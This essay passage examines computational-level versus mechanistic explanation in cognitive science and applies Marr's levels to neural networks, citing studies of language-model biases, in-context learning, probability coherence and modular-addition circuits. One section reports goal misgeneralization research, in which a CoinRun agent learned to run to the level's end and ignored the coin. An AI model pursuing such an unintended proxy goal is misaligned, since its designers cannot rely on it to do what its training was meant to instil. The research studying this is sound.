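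Experiments showed that the network receives velocity signals and produces position signals. Researchers then inferred that it integrates, because a change in position is the integral of velocity. Bechtel and Shagrir argue that this relation also explains why integration suits the task.

Egan uses a network model by the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung as a counterexample to Kaplan's conditions. Every unit in the model connects to every other, and none is reserved for input or output. The whole network settles into one of a continuous range of stable states, each of which stands for a different eye position. No single cell or smaller group of cells stores the position, so the position in the mathematical description does not correspond to any part of the network.

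A mechanist can reply that Kaplan's conditions also mention activities and organisation, which surely include the state of the whole network. Egan answers that the conditions, read this loosely, require only that some neural hardware carries out the computation. Kaplan told Egan in correspondence that only some of the variables need to correspond to parts. Egan seems to have shown that the strict version is too narrow. But the network holds its state because of how its units interact, and Egan agrees that describing those interactions would be mechanistic in an ordinary sense.

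### The function as an explanation

Egan thinks identifying the function already explains something. Once we recognise the network as an integrator, we can see what many velocities and positions have in common and predict where the eyes will point after unrecorded movements.

Knowing the function also lets us say when the system has made a mistake. One theory of reaching is that the brain subtracts the hand's position from the target's. If the hand is 20 centimetres to the right of the body's midline and a cup is 50 centimetres to the right, the hand has to move 30 centimetres. If the person is drunk and the result comes out as 36, the hand overshoots by 6 centimetres. Egan considers "the system miscalculated" a perfectly good explanation of this failure, and a different one from a spasm in the arm. A purely physical description of the cells would include everything they did, but not that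 their answer was wrong.

The obvious objection is that a mathematical description of behaviour explains nothing by itself. Kepler's laws describe how the planets move but don't explain why. Egan replies that planets don't compute Kepler's laws. Saying that a device adds means that some of its physical states stand for numbers, and that the states for 3 and 4 normally cause it to enter the state for 7. This is a claim about the inside of the device, though a very abstract one.

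That answers the objection but makes the claim harder to establish. Researchers have located the network that controls eye position and have some evidence about its states, but the students' predictions of film takings are no evidence that anything in their heads represented a probability distribution.

The philosopher Lawrence Shapiro also worried that if devices have nothing important in common physically, general statements about them may be "numbingly dull", like the statement that mousetraps catch mice. Egan points out that knowing two devices both add is much more useful, since it lets us predict their answers to an enormous range of sums, even if one is a pocket calculator and the other a brain.

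Egan accepts that the mathematical function alone does not explain why computing it is useful. For example, Shimon Ullman proposed that the visual system works out a moving object's shape from three views of four points on it, by finding the only rigid arrangement that fits all three views. This works because most objects keep their shape when they move. If most objects changed shape as they moved, as jellyfish do, the same calculation would often give the wrong answer. Egan therefore adds facts about the environment to the mathematics, whereas Shagrir and Bechtel make the relation between the mathematics and the environment the main part of the explanation.

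### Edges and the match with the world

Marr's theory of how the visual system finds edges shows what this relation is. Suppose the brightness along one row of an image is:

10, 10, 20, 50, 80, 90, 90

The changes from each point to the next are 0, 10, 30, 30, 10 and 0. The changes in those changes, or second differences, are 10, 20, 0, −20 and −10. They switch from positive to negative where the brightness is 50, in the middle of the edge. Gradual shading, such as 10, 12, 14, 16, 18, produces no such switch. According to Marr, the visual system blurs the image slightly, calculates the two-dimensional version of these second differences, and marks the places where the sign changes.

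So far this is only arithmetic, and Marr insisted that we need a reason to call such places edges. The reason is that the light reaching the eye often changes sharply at an object's boundary. Shagrir and Bechtel conclude that the calculation detects edges because it matches a relation in the world. This doesn't require an exact match or the best possible function. Even when a rough shortcut works, it works because it uses a real relation between a cue and an outcome.

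Shagrir and Bechtel imagine a world where surfaces are so spiky that depth changes abruptly almost everywhere. Marr and Poggio's theory of stereo vision requires depth to vary smoothly. If each eye sees four marks, there are 16 possible pairs, of which only 4 are correct. The smoothness assumption helps to pick out those 4 in our world, but it would not in the spiky world, even if the cells in the brain worked exactly as before. So we cannot tell from the mechanism alone whether it will succeed.

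The match between the function and the world explains why the system succeeds, but not how it came to compute that function. A key that fits a door opens it for the same reason whether a locksmith cut it to fit or somebody found it in the street. To explain why the brain computes a function that matches the world, we need a process such as evolution or learning, as in Simon's argument about adapted behaviour. Many mechanists accept causal histories as explanations, so they could describe that process and answer "why this function?" in their own terms, though they would have to mention the environment in which the system evolved or learned.

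Finding the match may require as much research as finding the mechanism. When a gannet dives for fish, the image of the water's surface expands on its retina. If the image is growing by 10% every tenth of a second, a bird flying at a steady speed will hit the water in about a second. Gannets accelerate as they dive, but Shagrir and Bechtel cite a 1981 study showing that the rate of expansion still carries information about the time to impact. Nobody could have learned this just from knowing that the world contains solid objects, though Poggio had suggested that such analyses need only that general knowledge.

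### What a system computes and what it should compute

Bayesian modellers explain a judgement by showing that it is the rational solution to a problem. On this view, the students made the predictions they did about film takings because those predictions were the best guesses. But Bechtel and Shagrir point out that Marr was interested in the function a system does compute, not the one it should compute.

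For the eyes, this may make little difference. Suppose the network loses 1% of its stored value every second. If the eyes start 10 degrees to the right, they will drift back to about 8.2 degrees in 20 seconds. A researcher following Marr might describe the function as integration with a slow leak, or leave out the leak as an idealisation. A researcher who starts from the ideal solution would say the network should integrate perfectly, and would treat the leak as a shortfall.

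The best way to guess the next symbol in a random sequence is to always name the more common one, but people don't always do this. A description of the ideal solution is therefore false as a description of what they do. It could still help to explain their guesses, but only together with an account of why they fall short. So "people do this because it is best" makes two factual claims, that their behaviour is close to the ideal and that something has made it so.

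Another difference is that Marr left the choice of representation to the algorithmic level, whereas Bayesian models, according to Bechtel and Shagrir, often specify it at the computational level, for instance by arranging animal species in a tree or a ring. The best arrangement depends on the question. If rabbits have a certain gene, hares probably have it too, and a family tree captures this. If rabbits carry a disease that animals catch by eating one another, foxes are more likely to have it than hares are, and a network of arrows from prey to predator works better. Bechtel and Shagrir see this as another match with the environment, because the arrows have the same structure as the process that spreads the disease.

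### Damage and delay

Suppose an injury destroys a tenth of the cells in the network that controls eye position. In a network like Seung's, where all the cells together store every position, the eyes might drift slightly wherever they were pointing. But if each position had its own group of cells, the eyes might hold still in most directions but not in a few. Before the injury, both networks would compute the same function, and it would suit the eye equally well. To predict the effect of the damage, we need to know about the parts and how they are connected.

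Response times also depend on something the function leaves out, but explaining them may not require knowledge of physical parts. *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument* (Rumana, 2025) discusses a further result from Saul Sternberg's experiments on searching a memorised list. People took as long to respond when the digit was on the list as when it was not. Suppose a list has five digits and checking each takes 40 milliseconds. Someone who stopped at a match would need three checks on average, or 120 milliseconds, when the digit was on the list, and five checks, or 200 milliseconds, when it was not. The equal times suggest that people check the whole list even after finding a match.

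This explanation mentions steps but no brain cells, yet Rumana thinks it fully answers the narrow question of why the times were equal rather than different. Similarly, we can explain why Socrates died rather than lived by saying that he drank poison. A full explanation of his death would have to include everything that made any difference to it. Rumana concludes that Piccinini and Craver's argument fails for narrow questions but is much more plausible for full explanations of a particular person's behaviour. For example, the steps of the search do not explain why each check takes 40 milliseconds instead of 400. To explain that, we would probably have to look at the brain.

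### Disagreements about facts and about words

Much of this dispute is about the word "explain". Egan says that we cannot fully explain cognition without understanding the neural mechanisms, and Shagrir and Bechtel offer their account as a complement to mechanistic explanation. They also agree with van Bree that the computational level characterises the phenomenon for which researchers seek a mechanism. All of these philosophers could give the same answers about why the brainstem network integrates, what would happen if the eye were different, and what an injury would do. They would still disagree about whether "because position is the integral of velocity" explains the capacity or only describes what there is to explain. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed that an explanation is a good answer to the question someone has asked. If he is right, the answer about position and velocity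 and a description of the cells can both be explanations.

It is less clear whether the disagreement about tasks is verbal. In Sternberg's experiment, participants pulled one lever for "yes" and another for "no". Suppose Sternberg had told a participant that their meanings were now reversed, but the participant misheard. The same brain events would lead to the same movement, but the answer would be wrong. Rumana argues that if tasks are independent of the mechanisms that perform them, as this case suggests, then a psychological explanation of how people get the answer right includes something that no description of the mechanism contains. A mechanist could reply that a task is just whatever a mechanism does, or what natural selection has shaped it to do. Rumana does not claim to have refuted this reply, and it is hard to think of an experiment that could refute it.

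Other disagreements are about facts. Experiments can show how close people come to the ideal solution and whether the states of a network correspond to the values of a function. Research can also show how often researchers have to revise their description of a problem after studying the mechanism. Physiologists tried for about a hundred years to explain how animals produce heat. They largely stopped around 1930, when they realised that the heat was a waste product the body could not use to do work. In this case, knowing what the body needs helped them decide which phenomenon to explain.

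Marr treated seeing as the single task of finding out what is where. In 1983 Mishkin, Ungerleider and Macko described two pathways in the brain, one that identifies objects and another that locates them. Milner and Goodale later argued that the second pathway is for guiding action. Shagrir and Bechtel point out that researchers did not distinguish these problems until they studied the mechanism. If such revisions are common, we may not be able to finish describing the problem before we start looking for the mechanism's parts.

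## Predicting neural networks from their training objective

Researchers had to study the brain before they noticed that seeing involves more than one task. The task of an artificial network seems easier to identify, because engineers write down the training objective before training begins. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, argue that the computational level therefore suits AI systems well. Many companies keep their networks' weights and training data secret, but anyone who knows the objective can reason from it to the network's behaviour without examining its internals.

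McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, had already made such an argument about language models. They used Anderson's three-part description of a problem. The goal is to predict each word from the words before it (autoregression), the environment is text from the Internet, and the limits are those of a transformer. People then use the trained model for other tasks, such as arithmetic or translation, but McCoy and colleagues expected the original task to still affect its behavior. They compared this to back pain, which the demands of walking upright do not fully explain because the human spine evolved in animals that walked on four legs.

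### Why probable answers should be more accurate

Suppose someone asks a language model to decode a message in rot-13, a cipher that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet. There is only one right answer, and how common that answer is in ordinary text should make no difference. McCoy and colleagues used Bayes' rule to explain why it makes a difference to a system trained on next-word prediction:

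P(answer | message) ∝ P(message | answer) × P(answer)

The first factor on the right is the likelihood, the probability of the coded message if the answer is correct. The second is the prior, the probability of the answer as a piece of text. For someone who has mastered the cipher, the likelihood is zero for every answer but one, so the prior cannot change the result. A trained network has only an imperfect estimate of the likelihood and rarely gives any answer a probability of exactly zero, so the prior also affects which answer it chooses.

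In one of their tests, the coded name "Naanguba" stood for Annathon, and GPT-4 answered "Annabeth". Suppose a network's estimate of the likelihood is 90 times as high for Annathon as for Annabeth, but Annabeth is 1,000 times as common in text. The odds for Annathon are then 90 to 1,000, so the network gives the right name a probability of only 8%. If the message had really said Annabeth and the network had been equally good at the cipher, the two factors together would have favoured the right name by 90,000 to 1.

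If the network became a thousand times better at the cipher, the odds in favor of Annathon would rise to 90 to 1. Better networks should therefore depend less on the prior, but rare answers should remain harder than common ones as long as the networks make mistakes.

McCoy and colleagues claim that a language model should behave in some ways like a system that calculates a likelihood and a prior, without claiming that it calculates either. They describe this as an analysis at Marr's computational level.

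They also predicted that models would do better at common tasks than at equally simple rare ones, because networks generally improve with the number of examples they train on. For example, rot-13, which people use online to hide puzzle hints, is about 60 times as common in Internet text as rot-2, which moves each letter two places. They expected common inputs to help too, but less. A rare input hurts performance only if the model needed experience with that particular input, whereas a rare answer is also at a disadvantage whenever the model is uncertain.

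### The tests on GPT-4

In 2023 McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. To vary the probability of the text, they took 100 sentences from a news service, replaced some words with less likely ones of the same length, and then shuffled most of the words of the altered sentences. "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became a question about dogs climbing a jungle, and then a jumble. These are some of GPT-4's results, including the counting result as Ku and colleagues report it:

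| Task | Easier case | Harder case |
|---|---|---|
| Counting letters | 97% (the answer is 30) | 17% (the answer is 29) |
| Decoding rot-13 | 51% (probable answer) | 13% (improbable answer) |
| Reversing a list of words | 97% (probable answer) | 53% (improbable answer) |
| Translating into Pig Latin | 42% (common version) | 23% (rare version) |
| Encoding into rot-13 | 21% (probable input) | 11% (improbable input) |

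When the researchers asked GPT-4 to spell 1,000 words that it reads as single chunks of text, it was right 99.9% of the time. So its failure at the ciphers probably wasn't due to an inability to tell which letters a chunk contains.

The counting result is stronger evidence than the cipher result. People would probably also find a jumbled message harder to decode, since they can use a sentence's meaning to catch mistakes, but someone who can count 30 letters can usually count 29. Ku and colleagues attribute GPT-4's difficulty with 29 to its occurring less often in text than 30, as the derivation would suggest.

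The derivation predicts which case will be harder, but not by how much. It would have fitted an accuracy of 90% for the answer 29 as well as it fits 17%. To predict the figure, we would need to know how precisely GPT-4 can count, which depends on its procedure. McCoy and colleagues intended their claims to be comparative. They did not say that language models cannot do these tasks, and they acknowledged that other prompts, such as telling the model to work step by step, can greatly improve accuracy.

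### Models trained to reason

Since then, developers have added large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the training program makes successful attempts more likely. OpenAI used this method to train o1, which writes out hidden reasoning before it answers. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested whether an early version of o1 still showed the effects of next-word prediction.

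The probability of the answer still affected o1's performance. Its accuracy at decoding ciphers ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. In all four tasks that varied the answer's probability, it also tended to write more hidden reasoning for improbable answers.

The difference between common and rare tasks had mostly gone, but this was partly because o1 made so few mistakes, so the researchers made some tasks harder. o1 had sorted words into reverse alphabetical order about as well as into alphabetical order, but when all the words began with "i", it did substantially better at alphabetical order. It also used far more working to form acronyms from the second letters of words than from the first letters, even though it was almost as accurate (99.9% compared with 100%).

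McCoy and colleagues conclude that we must consider every kind of training a system has had. This is sensible, but it weakens the method. Reinforcement learning should make o1 good at ciphers, and next-word prediction should make it worse when the correct answer is improbable. If the second effect had vanished, we could have attributed that to reinforcement learning. We can't work out from the two objectives alone how much each will matter, so they are compatible with a wide range of results.

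For later models, the evidence about common and rare tasks is less direct. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) used a method that writes instructions for a model. These instructions improved cipher decoding more for rare shifts than for common ones. They also helped two of the weaker reasoning models, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini at its low setting.

Newer models still have difficulty counting if the count is long enough. Dai and Fan (2026), in *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, asked more than 100 versions of language models to count rows of identical symbols, such as a's, and kept lengthening the rows. Each model counted reliably up to some limit and then suddenly failed. Past the limit, its answers were often round numbers such as 500 or 1,000, even when the true count was far away. Versions trained to reason often wrote several times as much as their ordinary counterparts,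 but their limits were only slightly higher, and sometimes lower.

A training objective based on human text can help explain these round numbers, because people write "500" more often than "487". It does not explain where the limit lies, or why several models' limits moved when Dai and Fan replaced the repeated letter with another symbol. Below its limit, a model counts accurately whether or not the answer is round, so the objective's influence on the answers is visible only after the counting procedure fails.

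Some researchers think reinforcement learning mostly changes how a model uses abilities it already has. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) builds this idea into a mathematical model, in which reinforcement learning selects among fixed skills without altering them. If the idea is right, the skills still come from next-word prediction.

In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) compared three stages of one small model on addition, the last of them after reinforcement learning. Writing out the steps raised the final version's accuracy by 6.2 percentage points but did not reliably help the earlier versions. When Dalton swapped the written steps between versions, all three did best with the final version's steps. Yet information about which digits to carry was about as easy to detect inside the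 network before reinforcement learning as after it. These results fit the idea that reinforcement learning improved the written steps more than the knowledge behind them. However, the final version's gain from writing out the steps was not reliably larger than the first version's, and addition is only one task.

### Memorising and generalising

A stricter test of the method is to train small networks on data whose every property the researcher controls. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues did this in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) to study in-context learning, in which a trained model adapts to examples in its input without changing its weights.

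One of their three tasks involves urns of coloured balls. The researchers create a fixed number of urns, each with its own mixture of colours. For every training sequence, they pick an urn at random and draw balls from it, putting each ball back, and the network has to predict the next colour. It can do this well either as a memorising predictor, which works out which training urn the balls probably came from, or as a generalising predictor, which assumes they could have come from any possible urn.

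Suppose there are only two colours and two training urns, one 80% red and the other 20% red. The first ten balls are six red and four blue. This result is 16 times as probable from the mostly red urn as from the other, so the memorising predictor gives the next ball a 76% chance of being red. The generalising predictor treats every mixture as equally likely beforehand, which is equivalent to adding one imaginary ball of each colour, and gives a chance of 7/12, or 58%. The memorising predictor does better on the training urns. But if the balls come from a new urn that is 60% red, it will keep predicting nearly 80% however many balls it sees, while the generalising predictor will approach 60%.

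Earlier researchers had found that networks trained on many tasks generalise, and that networks trained on a moderate number often generalise at first and memorise later. The objective alone doesn't explain why a network would ever generalise, because memorising almost always scores better on the training data.

Wurgaft and colleagues explained it by treating training itself as Bayesian inference. The network's prediction is a weighted average of the two predictors, and the weights are the probabilities that an ideal learner would give to each. The logarithm of the odds in favour of memorising is:

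η = γ × N^(1−α) × ΔL − ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β)

The first term represents the evidence. N is the amount of training, and ΔL is how much memorising reduces the average prediction error on the training tasks. The second term represents the prior, which favours simple solutions. K_M and K_G are the complexities of the two predictors. The researchers estimated them by compressing the code and data each predictor needs. The memorising predictor has to store every urn, so its complexity grows with the number of urns. The numbers α, β and γ depend on the network and the task.

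For example, suppose α is 0.5, γ is 1, ΔL is 0.1 and the second term is 5. After 400 training steps, η is 2 − 5 = −3, which gives memorising a weight of about 5%. After 2,500 steps, η is zero, so the two predictors have equal weight and the network should predict red with a probability of 67%, halfway between 76% and 58%. After 10,000 steps, memorising has a weight of more than 99%. If extra urns doubled the second term to 10 and left ΔL unchanged, the two predictors would reach equal weight after 10,000 steps, four times as many as before.

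The other two tasks were predicting the output of an unknown linear equation from examples and labelling noisy items. In each setting, the researchers fitted only α, β and γ to some of the results from 11 training runs, then predicted the rest. Across 72 sets of conditions, the formula's predictions closely matched the networks' outputs, with an average R² of 0.97 for the equations, an average rank correlation of 0.97 for the urns and an average agreement of 0.92 for the labels. The formula also correctly predicted that the time before a network switches to memorising grows faster than the number of tasks, although the last two switches observed departed from the predicted curve.

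This is one of the best examples of rational analysis because the researchers made the environment and so knew the prior. Whether in-context learning counts as ideal still depends on what counts as the environment. The memorising predictor is ideal if the environment is the set of urns used in training, and the generalising predictor is ideal if it is the process that produced those urns.

But besides the objective and the environment, they needed to assume that networks favour simple solutions and that prediction error falls with training along a power law. The formula fitted less well without these assumptions. The researchers also had to fit β to the networks' behaviour, and it was smaller for wider networks, which memorised more. Like resource-rational analysis, the method adds facts about the learner. The fit does not show that a network contains two predictors and averages them, and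 nobody has yet shown that the formula works when many more than two solutions are possible.

### Whether language models learn as Bayes' rule requires

Large language models train on text not designed for experiments, and their in-context learning seems less orderly. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested them for the martingale property. A learner has this property if its predictions stay the same, on average, when it generates further data and treats them as real. A Bayesian learner should have it when the order of the data does not matter.

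The generalising predictor for the urns has this property. After six red balls and four blue ones, it gives red a probability of 7/12. Suppose it imagines one more ball using its own probabilities. With a probability of 7/12 the imagined ball is red, and the next prediction is 8/13. With a probability of 5/12 the ball is blue, and the next prediction is 7/13. The average is:

7/12 × 8/13 + 5/12 × 7/13 = 7/12

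Imagining a ball adds no information, so the average does not change. Falck and colleagues point out that this matters when someone uses a language model to fill in missing data. Suppose a drug company has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a trial and asks a model to generate the other 50. If the model's average prediction drifts as it generates them, the company may stop or continue the trial because of results that nobody observed.

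Falck and colleagues gave language models 50 simulated coin tosses, some from biased coins, and asked them to continue the sequence. Over 25 further tosses, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian learner, with GPT-4 the main exception. Over 100 tosses, more of them fell outside it. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 departed clearly from Bayesian behavior in the main test. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also departed from it when the data were descriptions of patients' symptoms and diseases. They concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

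Long sequences are a harsh test. A model with a 1% chance of going wrong at each toss has a 22% chance of going wrong at least once in 25 tosses and a 63% chance in 100. The researchers recognised this, so they preferred short sequences and removed outliers.

A model could violate the martingale property and still be close to ideal for its own training objective. The experimenters knew that the order of the tosses did not matter, but in Internet text order often does. A row of zeros and ones on a web page may be computer code or a pattern in a puzzle, and a good predictor of web pages has to allow for this. Falck and colleagues suggest that additional training to follow instructions could also explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse on the coin tosses than the larger version of GPT-3. Either way, the results refute the claim that these models treat such data as a statistician would, but they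 do not show how close the models are to the best possible prediction of text.

### Coherence of probability judgements

Researchers can also ask a model for probabilities directly and check whether they are consistent. For example, the probability that something will happen and the probability that it will not should add up to 1. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) showed that models often break such rules in the same systematic ways as people do. When a model was asked the same question repeatedly, its answers varied most if their average was near 50% and least if it was near 0% or 100%, as people's answers do. Zhu and Griffiths suggested that the Bayesian sampler, a theory in which people adjust estimates based on a few samples, might explain both the models' and people's judgments.

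The pattern of variation is weak evidence for that explanation. Answers can't go below 0% or above 100%, so if their average is 2%, few of them can be far from it. The departures from the rules of probability are stronger evidence, but the noise theory showed how hard it is to infer a procedure from averages like these.

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven recent models on a more demanding rule. Suppose a model reads a news source's record and judges that there is a 70% chance the source is careful, and that a report has a 90% chance of being true if the source is careful and a 50% chance if it is careless. The report should then have a 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 78% chance of being true. Potash asked for each estimate separately, so that a model could not adjust one answer to fit another, and compared the calculated probability with the model's direct estimate.

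GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were nearly consistent, with average gaps of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger inconsistencies that remained when Potash reworded the questions. All seven models did well on the simpler artificial problems that stated every probability, although DeepSeek made persistent errors on some problems that gave every number. The largest gaps came from problems that described the evidence in words, such as "most sources are careful", and asked about a claim with several parts.

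The training objective does not explain these differences, because all language models learn to predict text. On the claims with several parts, Haiku and DeepSeek tended to give direct estimates that were too high to be consistent with their other answers, while Gemini's were too low. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the differences either. The two most consistent models wrote about 400 to 500 tokens (words or parts of words) of working per answer, while DeepSeek wrote about 16,900. Something else about the models must differ, such as their size, their data or their later training. Ku and colleagues regard departures from the ideal as useful because they show which behaviour needs an explanation at another level.

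Potash's comparisons used only 95 problems and tested a different rule from those Zhu and Griffiths tested, so we can't use the two studies to measure how much models have improved. But it would now be wrong to describe the best language models simply as incoherent, as people are.

### The coin at the end of the level

The training objective can lead to a wrong prediction as well as an incomplete one. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and must avoid monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else, and the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level.

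Anyone who knew this reward might predict that the agent would go wherever the coin was. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it often missed the coin and ran to the end of the level. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that the agent typically ignored the coin when it was in the middle of the level.

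The agent had not failed at its training objective. An agent that seeks coins and an agent that runs to the right-hand end earn the same reward on every training level, so the reward cannot favour one over the other, however long the training lasts. In the formula for the urns, ΔL would be zero, and the choice would depend entirely on which solution the network finds simpler. (Wurgaft and colleagues did not apply their formula to games.)

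Changing the training levels can make the reward distinguish the two. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in random places on some of the training levels, the agent made the mistake less often. The 2022 study found that after training with coins spread over just the last 20% of the level, the agent could find coins anywhere. Nobody could have predicted that 20% would be enough from knowing only that the agent is rewarded for reaching coins.

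The way an agent learns also matters. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a standard agent and one that used another learning method, both trained with the coin always on the right. The second agent kept learning in the new levels without any information about rewards, and the paper reports that it correctly went for the coin.

A computational-level description has to specify the function that a network computes, including for inputs it never met in training. The training objective specifies only how the engineers scored the network. "Go to the right-hand end" could serve as a computational-level description of the agent, since it explains the agent's behaviour in the new levels, but the researchers discovered this function by watching the agent in those levels. Before that, they knew the goal and the training environment exactly, and this information fitted both functions.

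Language models can have the same problem. Suppose every coded message in a model's training text used rot-13. A network that had learned 26 pairs of letters would predict those messages as well as one that had learned to count along the alphabet, but only the second could decode rot-2. Real Internet text contains some messages in rot-2 and other rare ciphers, but so few that learning to decode them improves the score very little.

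## Neural networks with the same score and different algorithms

Counting along the alphabet is a form of addition. T is the 20th letter, so rot-13 moves it to position 33. The alphabet has 26 letters, so we subtract 26 and get 7, the position of G. Mathematicians call this modular addition. Hours on a clock work the same way with 12 in place of 26, so a three-hour meeting that starts at 10 ends at 1.

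Small neural networks can learn modular addition perfectly, and researchers can inspect every weight to find out how. If a task ever determined the algorithm a network learns, we might expect a task this simple to do so.

### Two ways to add on a clock

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks to add numbers from 0 to 58, starting again from 0 after 58. With only 3,481 possible pairs, a network could store every answer in a table, but many of the networks instead represented the numbers as points on circles, like the hours on a clock. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that circles suit this task because adding the same amount to every number rotates the circle, so a few shared wave patterns can replace the table.

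Zhong and colleagues described two procedures that use the circle, which they call the Clock and the Pizza. Neel Nanda and others had already found the Clock, but the Pizza was new. A 12-hour clock can illustrate both. Each hour takes up 30 degrees, so 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90.

The Clock adds the angles. The total is 390 degrees, which is the same position as 30 degrees, so the answer is 1. But the network stores each point as a pair of coordinates, the cosine and sine of its angle, which are (0.5, −0.87) for 10 and (0, 1) for 3. To add the angles A and B, it has to multiply coordinates:

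cos(A + B) = cos A × cos B − sin A × sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A × cos B + cos A × sin B

The results are 0.87 and 0.5, the coordinates of 1.

The Pizza takes the midpoint between the two points. For 10 and 3 this is (0.25, 0.07), inside the circle at an angle of 15 degrees. The numbers 5 and 8 also add up to 1, and their midpoint is on the other side of the centre, at 195 degrees. The midpoints of all pairs that add up to 1 lie on one straight line through the centre. Pairs that add up to 2 have their midpoints on another line, 15 degrees further round. The twelve lines divide the disc into 24 slices, and the answer depends on which pair of opposite slices contains the midpoint. Doubling the midpoint's angle gives the answer, since twice 15 is 30 and twice 195 is 390, which is the same direction as 30. A network can do this with averages and absolute values, without multiplying its inputs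 together.

Both procedures give every possible answer c a score and choose the highest. On a single 12-hour circle, the scores for a + b are:

- Clock: cos(30° × (a + b − c))
- Pizza: |cos(15° × (a − b))| × cos(30° × (a + b − c))

The correct answer therefore gets these scores:

| Sum | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| 6 + 7 = 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 5 + 8 = 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 10 + 3 = 1 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 1 + 7 = 8 | 1 | 0 |

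The Pizza's extra factor shrinks the scores of all the candidates equally, so it usually leaves the winner unchanged. The Pizza fails only for numbers directly opposite each other on the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the pairs have different sums.

The networks of Zhong and colleagues had 59 numbers, so no two were exactly opposite. They also used several circles with the numbers in different orders, so one circle could make up for another's weak spots. When the researchers limited a Pizza network to one circle, it got 32.8% of sums right. With three circles, it got 91.4% right, while a Clock network got them all right.

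Both complete networks answered every sum correctly, so nobody could tell them apart by their answers, but the scores behind those answers differed. When the researchers isolated single circles in the Pizza network, the Pizza formula accounted for more than 99% of the variation in its scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula.

They also measured how the scores change when the point representing either number moves slightly. In the Pizza, only the midpoint matters, so moving one point has the same effect as moving the other. In the Clock, the effect of moving one point depends on where the other is. The two effects had a similarity of 99% in the Pizza network and 33% in the Clock network.

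The two networks had the same task but slightly different designs. The Clock network was an ordinary transformer, with attention that training could adjust. In the Pizza network, the researchers had fixed the attention so that it treated all symbols alike. When they gradually increased the share of ordinary attention, the networks switched fairly sharply from the Pizza to the Clock. Wider networks switched at a higher share. Only about a third of the one-layer networks met the researchers' standard for circles, and the researchers left the procedures of the others for later study.

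### Whether the two procedures really differ

Later researchers have disputed this account, although everyone can examine the same weights. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues had not explained how the Pizza doubles the angle. They had checked that the results were right for every possible input, so one step of their algorithm was still a description of a function. The paper offers an algorithm for this step, in which the units together approximate an integral.

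McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one more general algorithm. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us split a large modular sum into smaller ones. To add 10 and 3 on a 12-hour clock, we can first add their remainders after division by 3, which gives 1. Their remainders after division by 4 add up to 5, which leaves 1 when divided by 4 again. Among the numbers from 0 to 11, only 1 has both remainders. A sum modulo 59 can't be split this way because 59 is prime, but a network can do something similar. Each circle favours a group of likely answers, and the correct answer is the one that all the circles favour. McCracken and colleagues compare the general algorithm to a standard method of searching a network of links, which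 programmers can write with different data structures.

In that paper, the Clock and the Pizza could still be different ways of carrying out the general algorithm. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, went further and claimed that the Clock does not occur naturally. They downloaded networks that Zhong and colleagues had trained and studied all the units belonging to one circle as a group. In the supposed Clock network, the points filled a disc, as they should in a Pizza, instead of lying on the rim. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, those with ordinary attention were almost indistinguishable in this respect from those with fixed attention.

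Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also trained a simpler type of network that receives the two numbers side by side. Its points formed the surface of a doughnut rather than a disc. The researchers count both solutions as part of the same family, because a disc is a flattened version of the doughnut.

Part of this disagreement is about how much detail an algorithm includes. If the algorithm is "combine the evidence from several circles", all these networks share it. If it also includes how each circle produces its evidence, a network that multiplied coordinates would use a different algorithm from one that averaged them. Whether any trained network multiplies them is an empirical question, and the newer evidence is better because it covers the original networks and many more. If that evidence is right, something other than the procedure must cause the gap between 99% and 33%.

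*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) still presents the Clock and the Pizza as different solutions to one task, though it cites the work that unites them. It studies modular multiplication, for which earlier researchers had found a mix of wave patterns with no clear structure. The paper argues that this apparent lack of structure comes from how those researchers had arranged the numbers.

For example, on a clock with seven positions, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴. To multiply them, we can add the exponents to get 3⁶, which is 1. Multiplying directly gives the same result, because 2 × 4 = 8, and subtracting 7 leaves 1. If we list the numbers by their exponents instead of their size, multiplication becomes addition. So labelling the inputs badly can make two networks that use the same algorithm look as if they use different ones.

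### Fitting a line

The networks' answers were identical in modular addition, but in another well-studied task researchers have tried to infer the algorithm from small differences in the answers. Suppose a network reads the pairs (1, 3) and (2, 6) and has to predict which number goes with 4. The obvious answer is 12, since the second number in each pair is three times the first. In the experiments, the first item of each pair is a list of numbers, for example 8 or 20 of them, and the network has to account for a separate hidden multiplier, or weight, on each number. This is linear regression, and the network does it by in-context learning.

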